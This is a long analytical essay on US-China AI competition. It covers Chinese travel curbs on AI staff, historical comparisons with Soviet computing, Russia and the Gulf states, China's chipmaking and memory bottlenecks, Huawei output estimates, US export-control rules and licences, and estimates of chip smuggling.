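China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended these limits to leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard in September, says that some of their spouses and children now also need approval before going abroad, even for short trips. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many families the rule covers.

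Separate rules took effect on 15 September. They allow the authorities to ban people they deem a danger to China's industrial or technological security from leaving the country, The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.

Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. The government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. These measures leave founders and their investors with even fewer ways to sell their shares.

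In the short run, travel limits may well keep researchers from leaving for American companies. Many of those who moved to the United States in the past stayed there. Later, the limits could push young researchers who hope for an international career to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Researchers who stay will also find it harder to attend conferences and hear about unpublished work. The restrictions are too recent for anyone to have measured either effect.

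### Chinese laboratories advanced anyway

In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate's *China's Economy Is Rotting from the Head* that mounting signs of stagnation made the Chinese model look less exceptional. China's crackdown on its technology platforms was already well under way. Just over two years after the article, DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell sharply.

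Replying in the Taipei Times (2025), Acemoglu conceded that DeepSeek appeared to challenge his view, but did not think it settled the question. American and European researchers had developed the methods DeepSeek used, and its achievement was to combine them better than American companies had. Unlike most Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek had neither government money nor much official attention, and Acemoglu wondered whether it would stay as creative once officials were watching. The economist George Magnus (2025) made a similar argument the same week in *China's innovation paradox*, calling DeepSeek an island of excellence in a country that could go only so far without more political freedom.

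Part of this reply is now out of date. DeepSeek is now one of many Chinese companies with competitive models, and several of the others, including Zhipu, work closely with the government. DeepSeek now has a state shareholder, and its staff need permission to travel, but so far it remains one of China's leading laboratories.

The point about borrowed methods has held up better. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, Chinese laboratories still depend heavily on following American ones. They do contribute some ideas. DeepSeek, for instance, published a way to train models by reward that needs less computing power, in which the model tries a question several times and learns from how its answers compare. Laboratories in many countries have since adopted this method, but it improved an existing approach, and Acemoglu was asking whether China could produce the next one.

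The theory may also misjudge democracies. SOAS's *The 2024 Nobel Laureates are not only wrong about China* criticises the institutional argument for misunderstanding the West as well. Acemoglu himself accuses American AI companies of groupthink because they all put their money into ever larger models. Free institutions allow people to try different approaches, but they don't ensure that investors will fund them.

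### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because it had excellent mathematicians and engineers and spent heavily on science. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a small electronic computer working by 1951, one of the first in continental Europe. His BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, could perform about a million operations a second. The fastest American machine of 1964 was roughly three times as fast, so the Soviet Union was behind, but not hopelessly.

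Ideology damaged Soviet computing less than one might expect. In the early 1950s Soviet publications denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. But the armed forces wanted computers, and engineers kept building them. Soviet leaders, like Chinese leaders today, could attack ideas they considered dangerous and still fund the computers they needed.

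The more serious problem was that Soviet factories made small numbers of many different computers, and programs written for one did not run on another. IBM had solved this in 1964 with System/360, a family of large and small computers that all ran the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to build its own IBM-compatible family with its allies in Eastern Europe. Lebedev and others objected, some because they wanted to continue with Soviet designs and some because they wanted to work with a British manufacturer, ICL.

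The Soviet Union had a good reason to copy IBM's System/360, which promised access to a huge collection of existing software that the country badly lacked. But the first Soviet machines appeared only in the early 1970s, after IBM had replaced System/360 with its successor. Soviet engineers could start on each copy only after the original existed, and then had to work out how to manufacture it with worse components. The policy also took people and factories away from domestic designs that might have done better.

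Like Soviet engineers, Chinese laboratories follow American ones, but they can do it much faster. They can read a paper or test a rival's model within days of its release, while the Soviets needed years to reproduce a computer.

Money and talent could not make up for the way the Soviet economy worked. Planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets, so a factory had little reason to delay production to make its computers more reliable. A manufacturer that received bad components could not simply switch suppliers, and a dissatisfied customer could not buy elsewhere. Ministries also guarded their own projects. When the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network in the early 1960s, rival ministries resisted it, and the leadership approved only a much reduced version in 1970. Western export restrictions made these problems worse by limiting access to good computers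 and chipmaking equipment.

American companies made bad decisions too, but no single decision bound the whole industry. Digital Equipment Corporation built a large business in smaller, cheaper computers without needing approval from IBM or a government ministry. China today is more like the United States than the Soviet Union in this respect, because dozens of companies compete for customers and many rely on private money.

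The Soviet Union did much better in aerospace, which Beraja and colleagues cite as another case of a regime and a technology strengthening each other. Rockets suited Soviet institutions because the state was the only important customer and could easily tell whether a rocket flew, whereas computers became valuable mainly through the many uses ordinary companies and scientists found for them. Facial recognition is more like rockets in this respect, but language models are more like computers.

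### Russia today

Russia's best-known language models come from Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank. It launched its chatbot, GigaChat, in 2023 and released an open-weight model with about 700 billion parameters in late 2025. So Russia can still train large models, but none is near the frontier.

Sberbank built its main supercomputers with Nvidia chips before 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped making processors designed by Russian companies. Smugglers have since brought in some chips, but at a higher price and without the manufacturer's support. At the start of 2025, President Putin instructed the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI.

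The war also drove out many of the people Russia needed. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year. Arkady Volozh, a founder of the search company Yandex, left Russia and condemned the invasion. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024, and Volozh built what remained into Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI and was built partly by people trained in Russia. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract with Microsoft worth more than $17 billion.

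Facial recognition is again an exception. According to Beraja and colleagues, Russia has used it for political control and is among the world's leading producers. Russian and Chinese companies took half of the top ten places in a US government test of facial recognition accuracy. This fits the idea that a repressive state can support technology it wants to use. It also shows that this support may do little for the rest of the AI industry.

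Russia would struggle even without sanctions or emigration, because its economy is roughly an eighth the size of China's. It also has fewer large technology companies that could pay for data centres, and its government prioritises spending on the war.

### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have far more money to spend per citizen than China or Russia. Much of it is held in sovereign wealth funds, which invest each state's savings, mostly from oil and gas. Their rulers can provide land and electricity quickly, and both countries have good relations with Washington. But they need a US government licence to buy the best American chips.

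The United Arab Emirates showed in 2023 that a small state could briefly compete in open-weight models, when a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, then one of the best available. Models from the United States and China later overtook Falcon, and the country has since put much of its effort into data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs the country's main AI company, G42. The company removed Chinese equipment from its systems to reassure the US government, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

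In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI and its partners are to use one gigawatt, of which the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Saudi Arabia founded an AI company, Humain, the same month. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

The licences have been much smaller than these plans. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 would use around 70 megawatts. That is about a third of the planned power for the first stage in Abu Dhabi and less than 2% of that for the whole campus. Microsoft has separate licences for its own data centres in the Emirates, and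 American companies were expected to use most of the campus.

The arrangement gives both countries access to advanced computing, but little independence. The US government attached security and reporting conditions to the licences, and it could refuse future ones. The Gulf funds also own shares in American AI companies, which may earn a good return but do not give the funds an AI laboratory at home.

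Authoritarian rule probably helped the projects start quickly, and it doesn't seem to have been their main problem. Both states don't have many experienced researchers and have to attract most of them from abroad.

### Authoritarian rule, isolation and size

A small democracy would have many of the same difficulties as the Emirates. Few countries have enough researchers and customers to support several frontier laboratories, and nearly all countries depend on American chips. China is large enough to avoid the shortage of researchers and customers, so it can lose some founders to politics and still have dozens of companies left.

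Other obstacles come directly from authoritarian rule. Officials can destroy a company's business model without persuading a court, and they decide what AI models may output and whether their developers may travel. These powers have harmed Chinese start-ups but have not yet obviously damaged the quality of Chinese models. The damage could grow if China took the lead and could no longer borrow ideas from freer countries. It would then need more of its own researchers to pursue unpopular ideas and more of its founders to believe they could keep the rewards.

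It is harder to say whether isolation counts as a harm of authoritarian rule. Russia lost access to chips because its government started a war that few Russians had any power to stop. China faces export controls partly because of how its government uses technology, including against its own citizens, but also because it is large enough to challenge the United States. A democratic China might have faced some of these controls too. In the 1980s the United States put heavy pressure on Japan's semiconductor industry, although Japan was a democracy and an ally.

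## Whether China can make its own advanced chips

Export controls would matter much less to Chinese laboratories if China could make its own advanced chips. It already makes some AI chips. Huawei designs the most important ones, and SMIC, a Shanghai company, manufactures them. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and many have contained foreign parts. The Big Fund has invested in the industry for more than a decade, which provides a good deal of evidence on what state money can do for it.

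### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei first design the chip. They use specialised software, mostly from American companies, to arrange and connect billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. A separate company, called a foundry, then makes the chip. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, as Huawei did until American rules stopped it.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or add material to it. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer details. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has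 never sold one to China.

The foundry cuts the finished wafer into small rectangles called dies. A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. Memory makers stack thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The last main step is packaging, in which a company places the logic dies, which do the calculating, and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight memory stacks, and a packaging mistake can waste all of them.

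Few companies can do any of these steps well. A leading factory costs many billions of dollars, and the company with the most customers can spread that cost over the most chips and gets the most practice making them.

### Why money is slow to replace a supplier

An EUV machine has hundreds of thousands of parts, and more than 800 companies help ASML build it, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'den gelişmiş çip üretimi için kritik adım*. A well-funded newcomer would have to find or create substitutes for many of these companies. Extra spending on one part, such as the laser, would not make up for defects in another, such as mirrors that were too rough.

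Engineers learn much of what they need to know, such as which faults matter and how to correct them, from years of work rather than from manuals. China has tried to hire people with this experience. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) summarises a Reuters investigation which found that former ASML engineers, working under false names, had built a Chinese EUV prototype using parts from older ASML machines. But the project lacked optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

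Chipmakers also learn by producing in volume, because they find the causes of defects by examining large numbers of chips. A new factory needs customers to improve its yield, but customers prefer a factory whose yield is already high. State money can cover the losses during this period, as it did for the memory maker CXMT, and officials can steer customers towards the factory, but the learning still takes years.

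### SMIC without EUV machines

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with DUV machines. When a layer has details too fine for one DUV exposure, SMIC uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of error, since the patterns must line up to within a few nanometres.

An example with invented numbers shows how using DUV instead of EUV raises the cost of a working die. Suppose a chip has 10 very fine layers, and each exposure ruins 2% of the dies. EUV needs one exposure per layer, so 82% of the dies survive. DUV needs three per layer, or 30 in total, so only 55% survive. If a wafer holds 100 dies and costs $10,000 to process with EUV, or $13,000 with the extra DUV steps, a working die costs about $122 with EUV and $236 with DUV.

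A government could easily pay the extra $114, but the lost output is harder to replace. Each wafer needs three times as many exposures for these layers. If the machines work at the same speed, each one produces only 22% as many working dies, so the factory needs about four and a half times as many machines for the same output. DUV machines are in fact faster, so the real number of extra machines would be smaller. Export controls limit how many of the better DUV machines SMIC can buy.

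SMIC keeps its yields secret. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that yields for 7-nanometre chips are less than 50% at SMIC and about 90% at TSMC, which has long since moved on to more advanced chips. The paper notes that chips with such a low yield need state support to be affordable.

Defects ruin a larger share of large dies because each die has more area. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of SMIC's small phone dies worked, only 12% of dies near the maximum size of about 850 square millimetres would. This probably explains why Huawei reduced its AI dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the newer Ascend 950. At the same defect rate, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

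SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this advantage until 2030, since SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser and TSMC is improving too.

SMIC can nevertheless make a large number of AI dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, 20,000 a month could be enough for several million AI chips a year. Phone chips and other products take up some of SMIC's capacity, but for now Huawei is more likely to run out of memory than logic dies.

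### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT.

CXMT's capacity nearly tripled in two years, from about 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). Most of this capacity is for ordinary memory. Borecraft says CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory, while SemiAnalysis expects that figure to be only 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

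Wafer counts overstate how close CXMT is to its rivals, because stacking wastes many good dies. To take another hypothetical figure, if each die in an eight-layer stack had a 95% chance of surviving the process, only 66% of the stacks would work.

Estimates of CXMT's technical lag also differ. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, puts it one generation behind, shipping the equivalent of HBM3E memory in 2026. Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Borecraft reports that CXMT was aiming to mass-produce HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, by the end of 2026. That would leave it two generations behind HBM4, the newest foreign memory, so Epoch AI's estimate is probably closer.

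Huawei has designed its chips around this shortage. The Ascend 950PR uses slower memory, probably from CXMT. It is meant for the stage when a model reads a user's request, which requires a lot of calculation but less movement of data. Huawei saves its high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing the answer.

Memory is probably the bottleneck that state money is most likely to ease. CXMT already makes ordinary memory competitively and has had patient state owners. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, but that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to nine times over the same period. Huawei would then have more memory, but its chips would be too weak to use it fully.

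### China's own lithography machines

China has moved its own immersion DUV machines, the best kind of DUV machine, from prototypes to limited production, Li reported in July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their tools, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). But the most important of these machines uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, so China has not yet replaced the hardest part.

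EUV is much further off. The official goal is for the prototype that Reuters described to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date.

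The same month, a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of at least 15 watts. A more powerful source lets a factory print more wafers per hour, and ASML has sold machines with 250-watt sources since 2018. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the claimed output to that of Western and Japanese sources from the late 2000s and early 2010s. Getting from that level to 250 watts took roughly a decade. China may need less time because it knows the method works, but the light source is only one part of an EUV machine.

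Langdao Silex expects a commercial product in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. One of them, the South Korean materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, thinks such announcements may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. Another, Kim Hyung-joon, says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and attract more funding.

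Both explanations are plausible for a trade-fair prototype, but less so for the Shenzhen project, because its backers kept it secret. A machine that prints a few working chips in 2028 or 2030 would be an achievement, but SMIC would need many reliable machines to replace its current process.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei forecasts a total of the same size for 2026. The table below breaks down Epoch AI's 2026 estimate by chip and memory source.

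| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 |

Only 240,000 of these chips, or 16%, have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Many 910Cs also contain logic dies that TSMC made before it discovered that the customer was a front for Huawei. Huawei could therefore sell more chips in 2026 but struggle to sustain those sales once the foreign parts run out.

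Together, the 1.5 million chips provide about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a model that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell chips equivalent to 23 million H100s.

Huawei has announced that it will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It had earlier planned to launch the 960 in the fourth quarter, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Huawei has not said how many it will make. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

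### Where the 4% estimate comes from

Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China states that Huawei's chip production will amount to 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total processing capacity. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, after the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. McGuire opposed that decision.

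McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the chips' advertised performance. For the 4% and 2% figures, he assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and four million 950s in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10.1 million in 2027.

McGuire called these assumptions about Huawei very aggressive. His middle scenario had half as many Huawei chips, which lowered the share to under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic quoted the high scenario without saying so, which makes Huawei look stronger and weakens Anthropic's own argument that China is far behind.

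Epoch AI's later estimate also puts Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, but is based on fewer chips from both companies. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of all American production, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute.

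Counting other companies' chips hardly changes the comparison between China and the US. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese competitors such as Alibaba and Cambricon have together added a little under 30% to the computing power Huawei has produced. But McGuire estimates that Google's own chips added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025.

More optimistic forecasts usually concern how much of China's demand for AI chips its own producers will meet. The research firm Bernstein expects their share of the domestic market to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and their capacity to exceed the country's needs by 2028, according to Forkast. Morgan Stanley expects them to supply 86% of a $67 billion market by 2030.

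China could reach these targets and still be far behind the United States. The $67 billion is less than a tenth of what four American companies plan to invest in data centres and other assets in 2026 alone. Bernstein's forecast for 2028 is also hard to reconcile with the memory shortage, unless Chinese demand grows slowly.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 if China expanded its memory production far beyond most forecasts. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

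### Joining many weaker chips together

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 Blackwell chips. Based on the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, the Huawei system can do about 1.8 times as much calculation. But it needs more than five times as many chips and uses about twice as much electricity per calculation.

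Subsidies that have cut some Chinese data centres' power bills by half would roughly offset the cost of the extra electricity. But combining chips into a large system doesn't add to their total computing power, and every Ascend used in one cluster is unavailable to another.

Large clusters also waste time when chips wait for data from one another. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, but messages between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. The 72 chips in Nvidia's system can all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's design may work well for models that consist of many specialised parts and use only a few for each token, because the messages between the parts are small. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to check this.

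Software is another weakness. DeepSeek found that the 910C achieved about 60% of the H100's performance in practice, less than its specifications suggest. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete the training even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Meituan's success with LongCat 2.0 suggests that such problems can be solved. As Chinese laboratories use Huawei's software more, they will find more faults for the company to fix.

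Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 systems of linked chips to more than 370 customers, an average of fewer than three each. If each system had 384 chips, the average customer would have about 1,000 chips, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Some customers surely have far more than the average.

Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of older transistors could match the density of one layer of much newer ones. Huawei already uses the method in a phone chip, the Kirin 9050, and claims a 53.5% increase in transistor density, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

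AI chips are harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and run hotter. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of the largest dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

### Do export controls delay China or push it forward?

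Critics of the controls argue that China would have less reason to build its own industry if it could buy foreign products. ASML's finance chief made this argument in October 2026 against the MATCH Act, a proposed American law, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Like Nvidia, ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, because it would lose sales under tighter rules.

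China was already funding a domestic chip industry when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. The Big Fund was eight years old by then, and a 2017 national AI plan had listed hardware among China's weak points. Chinese leaders would probably have kept funding the industry even without the controls.

The export controls did create customers for China's chip industry. Nvidia used to have about 90% of the Chinese market, and more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in Epoch AI's records for 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Companies with access to Nvidia's chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. In May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei.

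Chinese officials have also steered customers towards domestic suppliers, through the conditions on power subsidies and the proposed preference in government purchasing. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order the chips, and could then order them only for certain institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. So Huawei might have had a protected market even without American controls, though probably a smaller one.

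Controls on Nvidia's best chips lead Chinese companies to order more from Huawei, but Huawei can't fill all those orders because other controls deny it EUV machines and foreign memory. An additional customer is therefore worth little to Huawei. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, says demand in China exceeds what the company can supply, so it has no plans for large exports, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

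Guaranteed demand still helps in the longer run, because it makes a new memory factory a safer investment and gives Huawei a reason to fund lithography companies that it might once have ignored. But these effects are slow, while the lack of equipment reduces output now. The evidence therefore suggests that the controls as a whole will delay Chinese self-sufficiency at least until 2030. It is much harder to judge whether China will eventually reach it sooner because of the controls, since nobody can observe how much Huawei and the state would have invested without them.

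The United States doesn't restrict most hybrid bonders, the machines that join stacked dies, so they offer a limited comparison with the tools it does restrict. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch manufacturer, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonder in March 2026. Access to foreign machines seems to have helped Chinese chipmakers without stopping China from developing a replacement.

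The argument for selling China more Nvidia chips to weaken Huawei is also poor while Huawei can sell everything it makes. It would become stronger if Chinese factories had spare capacity in 2028, as Bernstein expects, because an Nvidia sale could then take a customer from Huawei.

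## How Chinese firms obtain American chips

Chinese companies still get roughly two-thirds of their AI computing power from American chips, meaning chips designed by Nvidia or its smaller rival AMD, wherever they were made. They have bought some of these chips legally and got others from smugglers, and they rent many more in data centres outside China. State money makes little difference because the companies have the cash but lack permission to buy the chips. When US export controls have narrowed one route, Chinese companies have often used another more.

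### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls and issues the licences. Its first general restrictions on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly, so the limits did not cover them. A year later, BIS restricted these chips too, with much stricter limits on calculating speed.

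Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has only about 15% of the computing power of the H200, a better chip from the same period, but its memory is very fast, which makes it good at inference. BIS began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. It relaxed the requirement in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

The table shows how many chips ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers bought while each model was legal.

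| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and AMD MI250X | 2020 to October 2022 | 201,000 | 63,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024 to April 2025 | 33,000 | 22,000 |

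These purchases add up to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The unit measures computing speed, so it understates the usefulness of the H20, which according to ChinaTalk may be better than the H100 at running models for users.

From November 2023, BIS also required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, because a Chinese company could otherwise have avoided the controls on shipments to China by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS took a year to confirm that it did (CM Trade Law, 2026).

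In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge license applications for chips of the H200's class. They now decide case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial, under which they would normally refuse.

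Under the rule, a chip belongs to this class if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and it can exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's newer B200 is well over the limit at about 36,000.

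A seller must also show that its exports won't delay orders from American customers. It can ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

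The new policy covers only buyers in China and Macau. Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so a data centre in Shanghai is subject to looser rules than a Chinese-owned one in Singapore.

### Many licences, few deliveries

In November 2026 Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, used a power under the export control law to publish the licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000.

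The US approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the car maker BYD, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. But the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had granted their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) also reports approvals of about 150,000 chips for ByteDance and nearly 100,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi.

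An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approved chips would provide between 880,000 and 1.16 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix. That is at least 1.9 times as much as China had legally bought since 2020, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites a Reuters report from May that roughly ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The records list several of the biggest orders as not shipped, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China.

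China was partly responsible, because its officials delayed and limited orders for the H200, much as they had restricted the H20. The licences are therefore weak evidence of how much computing power China gained, and better evidence of what Washington was willing to let companies sell. The applications covered 3.4 million chips, which suggests strong demand among Chinese companies, although sellers may have requested more than they expected to deliver.

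BIS may not have checked the buyers carefully. The ChinaTechNews commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a company with an empty office at its registered address and ties to a sanctioned investment fund. The House committee says some companies named in Nvidia's applications may be fronts for smuggling. Nvidia says its licences came with strict conditions, and the Commerce Department says the January rule added significant security requirements.

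### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers supply the chips that the US government won't license for export to China. Typically, a company outside China orders servers, claims they are for its own data centre, and passes them on through brokers. Dealers in China then sell them, sometimes at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The dealers can work fairly openly because selling such chips isn't illegal in China.

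Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% probability that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and one based on dealers inside it.

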